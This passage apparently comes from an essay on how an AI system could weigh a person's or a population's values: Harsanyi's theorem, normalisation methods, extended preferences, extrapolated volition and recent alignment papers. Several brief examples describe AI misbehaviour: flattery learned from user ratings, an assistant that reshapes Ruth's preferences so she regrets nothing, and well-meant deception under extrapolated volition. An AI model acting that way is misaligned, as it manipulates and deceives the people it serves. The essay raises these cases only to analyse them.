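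Ann and Bob could get their fruit by either of two coin tosses. In the joint toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.

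The joint toss is worth *x*/2. To value the split toss, let *w* be the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and *v* the value of the reverse. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's ranking matters, and for her an apple is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is therefore worth 0.6*w*. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.8*v*. The split toss is worth half the sum of these, so

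*x* = 0.6*w* + 0.8*v*

This is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. We add the utilities because the Pareto principle lets us exchange two benefits that arrive together for an even chance of one or the other, and expected utility theory averages over chances.

The premises require only that the weights *w* and *v* be positive and, on this scale, add up to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy the theorem, and so do 0.99 and 0.01. In the earlier example of the ten people, the theorem rules out the Nash product and max-min as general rules, but it permits any of the three options. If each of the nine has a weight of 1, option A wins when the tenth person's weight is below about 2.57, C wins when it is between 2.57 and 24, and B wins when it is above 24.

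Rescaling a utility function has the same effect as changing its weight, so an unweighted sum may still count Ann ninety-nine times as much as Bob. Harsanyi thought that people who accept his premises must act as if they compared different people's utilities, even if they lack the facts to do so objectively. His view supports the claim that some set of weights is unavoidable, without supporting any particular set.

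Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't support utilitarianism either, since utilities that come from choices between gambles need not measure how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem needs a further premise to support utilitarianism. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with ten and another with none have about 3.2. Maximizing total utility would therefore favour the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both.

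Other critics reject the premises. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 on grounds of fairness. If a doctor has one dose of medicine and two equally needy patients, expected utility theory ranks tossing a coin no higher than giving the dose to one of them, though many people think the coin toss is fairer. The Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to respect unanimous preferences, can also conflict with coherence when people disagree about probabilities. A system that applies the theorem to a real population has to impose one set of probabilities on everybody.

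The theorem can be extended to people who haven't made up their minds. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent such a person by a set of utility functions rather than one. They extend the Pareto principle to cases where people agree in reserving judgement, and show that each way of picking one function per person then has a corresponding social utility function that is a weighted sum of those functions. Tom's indecision therefore doesn't prevent his values from being added to other people's, although the result doesn't determine the weights.

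One can also apply Harsanyi's theorem to a single person by letting each of her values take the place of a person. The Pareto principle is more doubtful in this case. Suppose Ruth can choose between two coin tosses. The joint toss gives her either both a finished book and time with her father or neither, while the split toss gives her one or the other. Each value has the same chance of being fulfilled in both tosses, so the principle implies that the tosses are equally good. But if Ruth insists that neither value should ever be sacrificed entirely, she has a reason to prefer the joint toss, because the split toss is certain to sacrifice one. Harsanyi's premises exclude this preference. Someone who wants a fixed rule may accept that, but can't use the theorem to show Ruth that she is wrong.

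### Choosing a common unit

Choosing a common unit for several utility functions amounts to choosing their weights, because multiplying a function by a weight has the same effect as changing its unit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord study ways to choose a common unit in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They focus on a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and weighs each theory by her confidence in it, but the problem has the same form for people and for values.

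The methods they compare rescale each function by a statistic of its own values. Range normalisation divides by the gap between the highest and lowest values. Armstrong used it in the default described earlier. Max-mean normalisation divides by the gap between the highest value and the average, which is what a person would gain, on average, by knowing what she wants instead of choosing at random. Mean-min normalisation divides by the gap between the average and the lowest value. Sen once mentioned it as an alternative to range normalisation that seems just as fair.

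Variance normalisation takes every option into account. For a function with values *u*₁ to *u*ₙ and average *m*, the variance is

σ² = (1/*n*) · Σ (*u*ᵢ − *m*)²

and the method divides the function by σ, its standard deviation. Two further methods also measure spread, one by the average difference between any two options and the other by the average distance from the median.

These methods can give different results even for a simple decision. Suppose Ruth has a free month and four ways to spend it. She could go on a writing retreat (a), stay with her father and write on a few mornings (b), stay with him and not write at all (c), or take a temporary job (d). In that order, the options score 1, 0.1, 0 and 0 on value X, her book, and 0, 1, 1 and 0 on value Y, time with her father. She gives the two values equal weight.

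Both functions already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation leaves them unchanged. Option b wins with a score of 1.1, against 1 for a. The standard deviation of X is about 0.42 and that of Y is 0.5, so variance normalisation scales X up more than Y. Option a then scores about 2.38 and b about 2.24, so under this rule Ruth should go on the retreat. In general, a wins when normalisation gives X more than about 1.11 times the weight of Y.

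| Method | Weight of X relative to Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Max-mean | 0.69 | b |
| Range | 1 | b |
| Variance | 1.19 | a |
| Average difference between options | 1.29 | a |
| Mean-min | 1.82 | a |
| Average distance from the median | 1.82 | a |

Ruth is the same in every row. Each of the six methods applies a single formula to both X and Y, so each can be called impartial.

The result also depends on which options are included. Suppose Ruth could also cut off contact with her father, which scores 0 for the book and −1 for him. She would never do it, but the range of Y is now 2, so range normalisation halves the Y scores and the retreat ranks first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow methods, which normalise separately for each decision, from broad ones, which normalise once over all the decisions a person might face.

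Narrow methods can also make a person's choices cyclic. Suppose one value has 40 per cent of the weight and ranks C above B above A. Two others have 30 per cent each, one ranking A above C above B and the other B above A above C. When only two options are available, every narrow method scores the preferred option 1 and the other 0 on each value, so the decision becomes a weighted vote. B beats A by 70 to 30, C beats B by 70 to 30, and A beats C by 60 to 40.

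A broad method avoids the cycle and lets some decisions matter more to one value than to another. Whether to lie, for example, can matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. But the method requires someone to supply a probability for every set of options a person might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that such a method is hard to use, and reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not offering a procedure, but a designer who needs a procedure can't use that defense.

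### An equal say for each view

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the choice of method is less arbitrary than it looks. They judge methods by a principle of equal say, which is that views with equal weight should, in some sense, have equal influence over decisions.

Max-mean and mean-min both fail in a simple case. Suppose one view holds that most options are about equally good and a few are terrible, and a second view exactly reverses it. It seems obvious that the two should have equal influence in opposite directions. But the gap between the highest value and the average is small for the first view and large for the second, so max-mean gives one of them far more influence, and mean-min favours the other.

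Range normalisation treats these two views alike but can give too much weight to absolute prohibitions. Suppose Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. The absolutist theory sorts nearly all options into permitted and forbidden, so the difference between lying and not lying covers its entire range. After range normalisation, the lie is as bad on that theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the other, and Sophie must tell the truth, even if her confidence in absolutism is far below 1 per cent. Methods based on overall spread reduce the influence of two-category views like this one.

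To go beyond examples, the authors offer two mathematical arguments. One measures the influence of a view by its distance from a flat function that gives every option the same value, since a flat function can't affect any decision. In Ruth's case, the closest flat function to Y gives every option 0.5, and the ordinary straight-line distance to it is

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1

The flat function closest to X gives every option 0.275 and is about 0.84 away from X. Multiplying X by 1/0.84, or about 1.19, gives it the same influence, and variance normalisation produces the same ratio. The two methods agree in general because, for a fixed number of options, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

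If distance is instead measured by adding up the absolute differences, the result is the method based on the median, and taking only the largest difference leads back to range. The authors admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure, but they like that it treats all directions alike.

Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one more vote will change the result when nothing is known about how others will vote. They consider how likely a tiny increase in a view's weight is to change the decision. For any two options, the chance of reversing their order is proportional to how far apart the view places them. So for every view to have the same chance of changing the decision, the average difference between options must be the same for every view. But some decisions also have higher stakes than others, as measured by a given view. Multiplying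 the chance of a reversal by the resulting gain, as measured by the view, gives a quantity proportional to the squared difference between the options. The quantity to equalise is then the average squared difference, which is proportional to the variance.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that variance is the best of these methods because it is the only one that both arguments support. They are right to hold this view tentatively, since each argument leads to a different answer under other assumptions that they also consider reasonable.

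Their principle is also easier to accept for some purposes than for others. They distinguish three possible purposes for normalisation: describing how strongly people really care, correcting for unfair influence when some care much more than others, and supplying a common scale when there is no fact about who cares more. An equal say makes sense for the second and third, but the authors disagree among themselves about whether it has anything to do with the first. If one person has much more at stake than another in most decisions, giving both the same variance hides that. Normalisation can also hide differences between one person's own values. Ruth may love her father deeply and mildly enjoy crosswords, and normalising the two values removes the difference. Her weights then have to restore it, so the system still has to learn them.

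Equal influence in this sense is also calculated in advance, as an average over everything that might happen. In the ten-person example, variance normalisation makes the tenth person count only about 1.03 times as much as each of the others, so Option A still wins and she gets her worst outcome. Protecting a minority value takes a rule designed for that purpose.

### Armstrong's axioms

Armstrong, who worked on the same problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compared the methods by the axioms they satisfy. The basic axioms require that only a value's scores for the available options matter, that small changes in weights have small effects, that the rule normalises each value's scores separately before adding them, and that the options' labels make no difference. All the methods he compared satisfy these axioms, but they differ on four further conditions.

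Reflection requires that if someone's preferences reverse exactly, her normalised function does too. Cloning requires that listing an option twice makes no difference. The other two conditions concern irrelevant information. Suppose a person will see how a coin lands. The coin affects nothing she values, but seeing it gives her more possible plans, such as doing one thing on heads and another on tails. Weak irrelevance requires that removing the coin leave her normalised function the same, and strong irrelevance requires this even when she might see something else instead.

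| Method | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Max-mean | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mean-min | no | no | yes | yes |
| Average difference | yes | no | no | no |
| Variance | yes | no | yes | no |

Range, the crudest method, is the only one that passes every test. Variance can fail the cloning test badly, as the example of Ruth's free month shows. If option a appears twice, as two identical writing retreats, the standard deviation of X rises to about 0.47 and that of Y falls slightly, to 0.49. This duplication alone makes the retreat lose to option b, by about 2.25 to 2.11.

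A defender of variance can reply that options should be weighted by their probability, not by how many times they appear on a list. Two identical retreats would then share the probability of one, so the result wouldn't change. This works, but it again relies on somebody's probabilities. People who worked on the problem together found plausible conditions that favour range and plausible arguments for variance.

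Armstrong also looked for cases in which the right scale is beyond dispute. The easiest is perfect symmetry, where swapping the options in pairs turns one utility function into the other. If both functions also have equal weight, nothing distinguishes them, so one should simply add them. *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) extends this to unequal weights and less symmetrical cases. Its example uses two functions that, after rescaling, assign the same five values (−1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5) to five options in different orders. One can instead imagine a single function over five labels and a person who is unsure which label belongs to which option. Her uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty about facts, so she should weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities, which means adding the rescaled functions with those weights.

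Cotton-Barratt suspected that this drew a conclusion from too few assumptions, and that the answer might depend on how Armstrong first matched labels to options. Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same recommendation. His argument can't settle which method to use, because all the methods give the same result whenever two functions share the same set of values. They give different results in cases like Ruth's, where no rescaling makes X and Y match. Armstrong called the argument suggestive, not a proof.

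### Extended preferences

If there were facts about how one person's gains compare with another's, a rule could use them, and nobody would have to choose a statistic. Harsanyi thought we could get these facts from preferences. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming anyone, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. To rank outcomes, she has to compare, for example, being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry. Her ranking puts both lives on one scale, and her equal chance of living each one gives them equal weight.

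An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of two diners, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Some philosophers doubt that this makes sense, since Makena couldn't possibly be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman see no special difficulty. They argue that a man can falsely believe he is the philosopher David Hume, and that whatever explains this belief should also explain the wish to be someone else. People can also prefer things that they know won't happen.

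The difficulty arises when people's extended preferences differ. Harsanyi thought they wouldn't differ if the alternatives were fully described. If one person prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet, he thought the description must have left out the causes of those tastes. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement above money, while Neil has the opposite ranking. Their upbringings may explain the difference, but adding those upbringings to the description doesn't remove it. Olga still has a low opinion of a banker's life, even one that includes a love of banking and everything that caused it.

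So the system would have to combine people's extended preferences into one ranking, and would need a rule for doing so. The original problem has returned at a higher level, and here even modest conditions can conflict. Suppose Olga and Neil are the only people concerned. Olga would rather be an academic than a banker, and Neil would rather be a banker than an academic. Both also agree that it would be better to be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, because she would be more successful, and better to be Neil the academic than Olga the academic, for the same reason. If the ranking respects each person's preferences about their own life, and also everything on which both agree, it runs in a circle:

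Olga the academic > Olga the banker > Neil the banker > Neil the academic > Olga the academic

One could break the circle by requiring every rational person to accept each individual's ranking of their own possible lives. Olga would then have to agree that Neil is better off as a banker. But she may value scholarship more, even in a life with Neil's tastes, and still be rational and well informed in the usual sense. Greaves and Lederman conclude that the approach has three options, all bad. It can override people's preferences about their own lives, leave most comparisons between people undecided, or accept an account in which the link between preferences and what is good for people is holistic and has no firm starting point.

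Defending a fixed rule by appealing to extended preferences is also awkward, because ranking a life with one set of tastes above a life with another is itself a meta-preference. Someone who uses such rankings to set the rule's scale can't consistently say that people's meta-preferences should have no influence.

### Why some default is unavoidable

Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both suggested that no normalisation is less arbitrary than the others. If so, a fixed rule can treat people alike only in a sense that somebody has picked, such as giving everyone's utilities the same range or variance. The natural reply is that somebody has to pick, because a system that adds utilities without normalising them still uses whatever units its designers happened to store them in. A system that refuses to compare values can still rank b above c for Ruth, because b is better for her book and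 no worse for her father. But it can't choose between a and b, so whatever breaks the tie, whether habit or the order of the list, in effect determines how her values are weighed.

Breaking values into smaller parts doesn't help either. Jennifer Rose Carr proposed that people who are unsure about morality should divide their confidence among particular claims instead of whole theories, so they would have no theories to compare. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, argues that comparisons need a justification whether they are between claims or between whole theories. This matters for Armstrong, whose procedure builds a person's values out of thousands of small comparisons.

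A rough scale is sometimes enough. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) counts one social change as better than another when its total gain is at least as large under every utility function compatible with what is known. For the ten people, if we knew that the tenth person's unit was worth no more than twice anyone else's, A would have a higher total than C under every permitted scale. For Ruth's free month, the six methods give X between 0.69 and 1.82 times the weight of Y, which rules out c and d but doesn't decide between a and b. A designer could therefore make the contested choice of method only for decisions on which the plausible methods disagree.

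Following people's own meta-preferences, with a default for those who have none, still requires that choice. The default decides for Tom exactly as a fixed rule would, and it also determines how strong Ruth's view must be to make a difference. Suppose each of her values starts with a weight of 1, and her meta-preference fully endorses time with her father but doesn't apply to the book. With range as the default, she stays with him even without the meta-preference. Under variance normalisation, her meta-preference needs a weight above about 0.07 to change the recommendation from the retreat to b. Under mean-min, it needs a weight above 0.64.

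The argument that some default is unavoidable applies only where people disagree or have expressed no view. Ann and Bob may want different scales, and there is no third person whose preferences could settle the matter, so there is a good case that a common rule is fair. Ruth, by contrast, is weighing two things she values herself, her book and her time with her father. If she has a clear view about how they should count, a designer who applies variance normalisation instead is overruling her with a statistical convention she may never have heard of.

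## Letting reflection decide how values are weighed

A designer would have a better reason for overruling Ruth if she were wrong by her own standards. She may not know how ill her father is, or how rarely a novelist gets a second offer like this one. Or she might think her father should count for more only because an aunt once made her feel guilty, and would drop the view if she noticed where it came from. Supporters of the third position think present meta-preferences are often too poorly informed or too hastily formed to rely on, so they would take the weights from Ruth's idealised preferences instead.

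### Full-information theories

According to a full-information theory of value, what a person has reason to value depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Aron Vallinder's dissertation *Preferences: Elicitation, Extrapolation, and Aggregation* divides the subject into three problems: finding out what people prefer now, working out what they would prefer with full information, and combining the results if informed people still disagree. Solving the second problem requires saying what full information includes and in what sense the informed preferences still belong to the same person.

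The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has long leaned towards a view of this kind, collects examples of the errors it is meant to correct. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that the same money would probably save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, and he would give it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Unlike Alfred, Denny already has the relevant facts, but reflection would change how much weight he puts on them, so his case is closer to Ruth's.

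An informed person's wishes for herself can be a bad guide for someone who knows less. The real Ruth has reason to talk to her father's doctor, but an informed Ruth, who already knew how his illness would develop, would not. It is therefore better to ask what the informed Ruth would want for Ruth as she is now, including how she would want the real Ruth to weigh the book against her father.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

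The best-known proposal of this kind in AI safety is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which suggested that an AI should act on what humanity would want under better conditions. The LessWrong Wiki explains extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B can work out that Fred would ask for box B if he knew this too, and give him that box.

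Yudkowsky's definition goes well beyond missing facts. It has four conditions, which would apply to Ruth roughly as follows:

- She knows more, for example about her father's illness and her own prospects as a writer.
- She thinks faster, so she can follow arguments that would otherwise take her years.
- She is more the person she wishes she were. If she wishes she were less ambitious, the extrapolated Ruth is less ambitious.
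- She has "grown up farther together" with other people, so her views have developed in their company and in response to theirs.

The AI then acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, sets more demanding conditions, under which people would know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments, and understand themselves perfectly. Arbital recommends the proposal only for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals.

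Under this proposal, nobody would have to choose Ruth's weights. The AI would predict how she would trade off her book against her father after all this reflection, and weigh the two values accordingly. Her predicted choices would already put both values on one scale, so the AI wouldn't need range, variance or any other statistic to do that.

Yudkowsky's definition ends with a clause about the method itself. The AI should find these wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". If Ruth wouldn't trust a version of herself that had spent a thousand years alone with philosophy books, the AI shouldn't ask that version. But "we wish" could refer to Ruth's present wishes or her extrapolated ones. If it refers to her present wishes, her present meta-preferences are still final, but they determine how she reflects instead of how her values are weighed.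 If it refers to her extrapolated wishes, the AI needs a way to extrapolate her before it can find out how she wants to be extrapolated.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky considered this version obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because it didn't distinguish between a process for an AI to start from and a description of a good world to live in. The page also lists two main problems: the process would be enormously difficult to build, and human values may not converge.

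Armstrong gives such extrapolations very little authority. He points out that a person can come to endorse almost anything under the right conditions, which might include drugs or brain surgery, and that the conditions in Yudkowsky's definition are far from ordinary life. His procedure doesn't directly count the preferences of an extrapolated Ruth. If Ruth now wishes her preferences were more like those, her wish counts as one more meta-preference.

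### Wei Dai's objection and Armstrong's replies

Wei Dai thinks this leaves too much to people's present views. In a discussion under one of Armstrong's posts, he asked what would happen if total hedonic utilitarianism were true. An AI that followed Armstrong's compromise between a person's values might then devote only a small fraction of the universe's resources to the one thing that matters. Dai would call that a terrible outcome. He was objecting to a plan that assumes no such theory is true, not defending the theory itself.

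He also objected that many people have meta-preferences that seem terrible. Others merely have different ones, which would probably lead them to different final values, and if there is a moral truth, they can't all be right. He would worry less if Armstrong's procedure were for someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. Armstrong wants the procedure to produce a stable utility function, so any mistakes in its inputs could become permanent.

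Dai would rather wait. He has a small hope that people will find a way of doing philosophy that most philosophers can see is right, as happened with the methods of mathematics and science. If that takes too long, he wants global coordination so that competition doesn't force anyone to fix their values early. He thinks schemes like Armstrong's are necessary only because of the race to build advanced AI. Another commenter replied that somebody eventually has to hand over to a framework or method of reflection specified in advance, and that Armstrong's wasn't obviously far from a good one.

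Armstrong said he would give more weight to the first-order preferences of people with terrible meta-preferences. Suppose a man has joined a sect that teaches that loving one's children is a weakness, and he wants his love for his daughter to count for nothing. If his love has a weight of 0.8 and he rejects it completely with a meta-preference of weight 1, Armstrong's formula reduces the love's weight to zero. If the system halves the weight of the meta-preference, the love keeps a weight of 0.3.

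This helps the man in the sect but not Harriet, another of Carlsmith's examples, who has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. If the system halves the weight of her meta-preference, her sadistic desire counts for more. To treat these two people differently, the system has to know which meta-preferences deserve trust, and it can't determine that from their level. Armstrong said he was working on how to identify meta-preferences that people hold confidently out of ignorance. Any test for them would need a standard of better judgement, which the third position is meant to supply.

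Armstrong also thinks moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, is poorly defined, and that on some versions different people could have different moral truths. He said he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular moral theory. If strong evidence for a theory appeared, designers could build the theory into the procedure, or tell people about the evidence and let their preferences change. Telling people would work only for those who already care about such evidence, so it doesn't help with the people Dai is worried about.

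Dai also argued that if MacAskill wants to discover his values by doing philosophy, an AI that follows his meta-preferences has to learn to do philosophy, which is as hard as the problem Armstrong hoped to avoid. Armstrong answered that the AI could simulate MacAskill until the simulated MacAskill thought he had found a good method, or look for a method MacAskill would accept. But Armstrong expected the procedure to actually produce something MacAskill would understand and find rather untidy, and he thought that was adequate.

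Under both positions, an AI would treat someone like MacAskill similarly, since his own meta-preference is to reflect. The positions differ over people who don't want to reflect, or who want to protect a belief from examination. Armstrong would follow these people's meta-preferences, perhaps giving them less weight. Dai thinks that if there is a moral truth, these people need what he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which the AI would apply better methods of thinking than the ones they would choose.

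### Which kind of reflection

This kind of paternalism needs a standard of good reflection that doesn't depend on the person, and several critics doubt that one exists. Franklin and colleagues observe that definitions of idealised preferences usually require full information, rational reflection, enough time and no pressure. They argue that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. A person may feel that the more emotional parts of her life reveal her true preferences, and some research has found emotional decisions to be more consistent than unemotional ones. It isn't obvious that Ruth would judge how much her father matters better after a quiet year of thinking than at his bedside.

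Full information seems harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, since anyone who wants a diamond has a reason to find out which box it is in. Carlsmith accepts that information matters for correcting mistakes about means. But many people who like full-information theories also believe that facts alone can't determine what anyone should value for its own sake. Carlsmith points out that if they are right, more facts won't resolve a conflict between two such values. If Ruth can't work out how to weigh her book against her father from what she knows now, she may still be unable to when she knows everything.

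A person may also find it hard to recognise their fully informed self. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, to suggest how much full information would require. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines and can't explain why in terms Carlsmith understands. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced this being.

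That agreement doesn't settle much. In another example, Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether the right kind of reflection includes reading it. After reading it, he would say it does. The result of reflection is supposed to be what makes something valuable for him, so there is no separate answer to check it against, as there is when someone works out what time it is.

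Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a method of reflection. One is for the designer to choose it without consulting the person. But choosing conditions such as empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm mood involves judgements about what matters that the facts don't dictate.

The designer could instead use the person's actual views about reflection. These views may conflict or be mistaken. Ruth might endorse careful argument in general but reject it if she learned that it would end her love for her father. Carlsmith doesn't see why her views about method should automatically prevail over the things she loves. The same doubt applies to the first position, though Armstrong's version partly answers it by letting a strong value remain despite a weak meta-preference against it.

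Finally, the designer could use the views about reflection that the person would have after reflecting. This is circular until the designer specifies how she should reflect, and it isn't enough that she would endorse the method after using it. A process that brainwashed Ruth into caring only about paperclips could also convince her that it had made her wiser. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of Ruth have to approve each step after thinking about it for a thousand years, the designer still has to justify choosing ten copies rather than a hundred.

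### Two reasonable procedures for Ruth

In the original choice, the residency is better than staying at home if the book weighs more than about 1.43 times as much as her father. Suppose Ruth's past choices imply a ratio of 1.5, and she agrees to reflect in two ways before deciding. She will spend a week looking after her father, to see his illness up close, and a week away from everyone, thinking about her life as a whole and what she wants to have done with it.

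Both weeks are sensible, and she could reasonably take them in either order. She could get to know the situation first and then step back from it, or work out her principles first and then test them against experience. Suppose the week with her father moves the ratio halfway from its current value towards 0.5, and the week alone moves it halfway towards 2.5.

| Procedure | Start | After first week | After second week | Choice |
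|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father, then alone | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 | residency |
| Alone, then father | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 | stay |

Ruth has the same two experiences in each row, ends with the same information, and could sincerely endorse either result. More reflection of the same kind doesn't help, because if she keeps alternating, the ratio settles into a cycle of about 1.17 after each week with her father and 1.83 after each week alone, so the decision depends on when she stops. If each week affected her less than the one before, the ratio could settle at a single value, but that value could depend on how quickly the effect faded.

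A designer could average the two final results, but would again have to choose weights, this time for two versions of Ruth. With equal weights, the average is 1.5 and Ruth goes abroad. If the procedure that ends with her father counts twice as much, the average is about 1.42 and she stays.

The two procedures disagree with these numbers, but real people's conclusions may depend less on the procedure used. Carlsmith takes seriously the hope that many different methods would reach the same result, and thinks that even partial agreement would be useful. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, whatever else they disagreed about. Both of Ruth's procedures likewise reject giving up the book for good to see her father slightly more often. If that option scored 0 for the book and 1.1 for her father, it would beat staying at home only if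 the ratio were below a third. Reflection may therefore be better at ruling out bad weights than at finding the right ones.

How much a person should rely on reflection also depends on how firm her values already are. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that people with no firm values have almost everything to gain from deferring to their idealised selves, while people with firm values can also lose something they think is worth fighting for. By that reasoning, reflection suits Tom better than Ruth. He has no view to give up, so a prediction of what he would think after reflecting could serve as his default rule in place of a statistic such as range or variance.

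Carlsmith ends up treating his idealised selves as advisers he can ignore. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject him. This is good advice for someone who will make the choice themselves, but it is harder for an AI system to use, because the system may have to act before the person has decided which adviser to trust.

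### Attempts to put reflection to work

A system that helps a real person reflect can avoid predicting an idealised one. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a system that does this through conversation. It builds a separate reward model for each user, which judges whether an AI agent's behaviour fits that user's values. The user names a value, such as respect, looks at varied examples of the agent's behaviour and explains what is good or bad about each. A language model then guesses which features the user cares about and suggests others. The user responds, and starts again if the suggestions have changed their mind. The system then asks about the case it finds most uncertain, and a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases.

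In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo decided whether an agent gathering apples among other agents' orchards was behaving respectfully. The reflective dialogues lasted about 16 minutes on average, and each person then labelled 50 scenarios. The reward models agreed with their user's labels 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the dialogue. These figures weight both kinds of label equally, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the second study, nine people chose whom a self-driving car should endanger when it couldn't avoid harming someone, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent.

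The comparison with ordinary machine learning was mixed. Small neural networks trained on 30 of each person's labels scored 59 per cent in the apple study. In the car study they scored 79 per cent, well above the dialogue system, which used only six examples per person in that study. There were few participants, and they were similar to one another. The dialogue system ran on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current models.

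Most participants used conditional rules or put some features strictly before others, rather than adding features up. One person in the car study described turning to new factors when the first ones were equal. A single weight for each feature would describe such people poorly, so a system that collects only weights could misrepresent them from the start.

The system's suggestions also changed how some participants defined respect. Everyone labelled the scenarios after the conversation, so we can't tell from the results whether the dialogue uncovered their values or helped to create them. Better predictions are useful either way, but they aren't evidence that participants ended up with the right values, because a dialogue could improve predictions just as much by simplifying people's views.

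Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take it for granted that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how. Their model treats a person's preferences as a state θ that changes over time along with the world and her beliefs. The system tries to improve her well-being, but it may not follow a plan that breaks any of several constraints. One of them is reflective endorsement:

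D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens up to time T, θ_T is the person's preferences at that time, and D measures how much she would then wish things had gone differently. The system may follow only plans that keep this regret at or below the limit ε.

This constraint has a weakness, because the system can satisfy it by changing the person who does the judging. Suppose Ruth's assistant sends her abroad and then surrounds her with praise for her writing until she hardly thinks about her father. At the end she regrets nothing. Kanwal and Tran separately limit influence, which they measure by comparing the person's preferences under the system's plan with what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Ruth's ratio would have reached 1.6 under the baseline but reaches 4 with the assistant, the difference of 2.4 counts as influence, and a limit of 1 on total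 influence would forbid the plan.

Three further constraints limit conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments, stop the system from making her factual beliefs less accurate, and favour keeping her options open when her preferences are uncertain. The paper is a mathematical sketch with no experiments. It leaves open how to measure regret, which baseline to use and how strict the limits should be, and Kanwal and Tran don't claim their constraints are the only correct ones. They call the constraints meta-preferences, but the model doesn't require the person to hold them. If Ruth wanted a teacher to transform her taste completely, a strict limit on influence would hinder that. To allow it, the limits would have to depend partly on her own wishes about how she changes, so her present meta-preferences would matter again.

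Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue against trying to work out what idealised people would want. They start from the difference between what people say they want from AI and what they reward. Users say they value honesty, for example, but tend to give better ratings to answers that agree with them, so a system trained on their ratings learns to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be competent within strict limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to different people's values only within those limits. The AI may not lie even if the lie would make a patient more likely to take her medicine, because they don't treat honesty as one value to weigh against others.

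Kazeev and Phan defend these limits by arguing that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs, honest advice and predictable rules. They think this gives their proposal an advantage over Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would deceive people if it concluded that idealised people would approve of some well-meant deception, while an AI with a fixed rule of honesty would not. The defence is weaker for absolute limits than for a strong presumption, because in the medicine case lying serves the goal. Kazeev and Phan also say that the limits express what people aspire to when they reflect, but their evidence comes mostly from surveys and behaviour, and they don't test what anyone would endorse after reflection.

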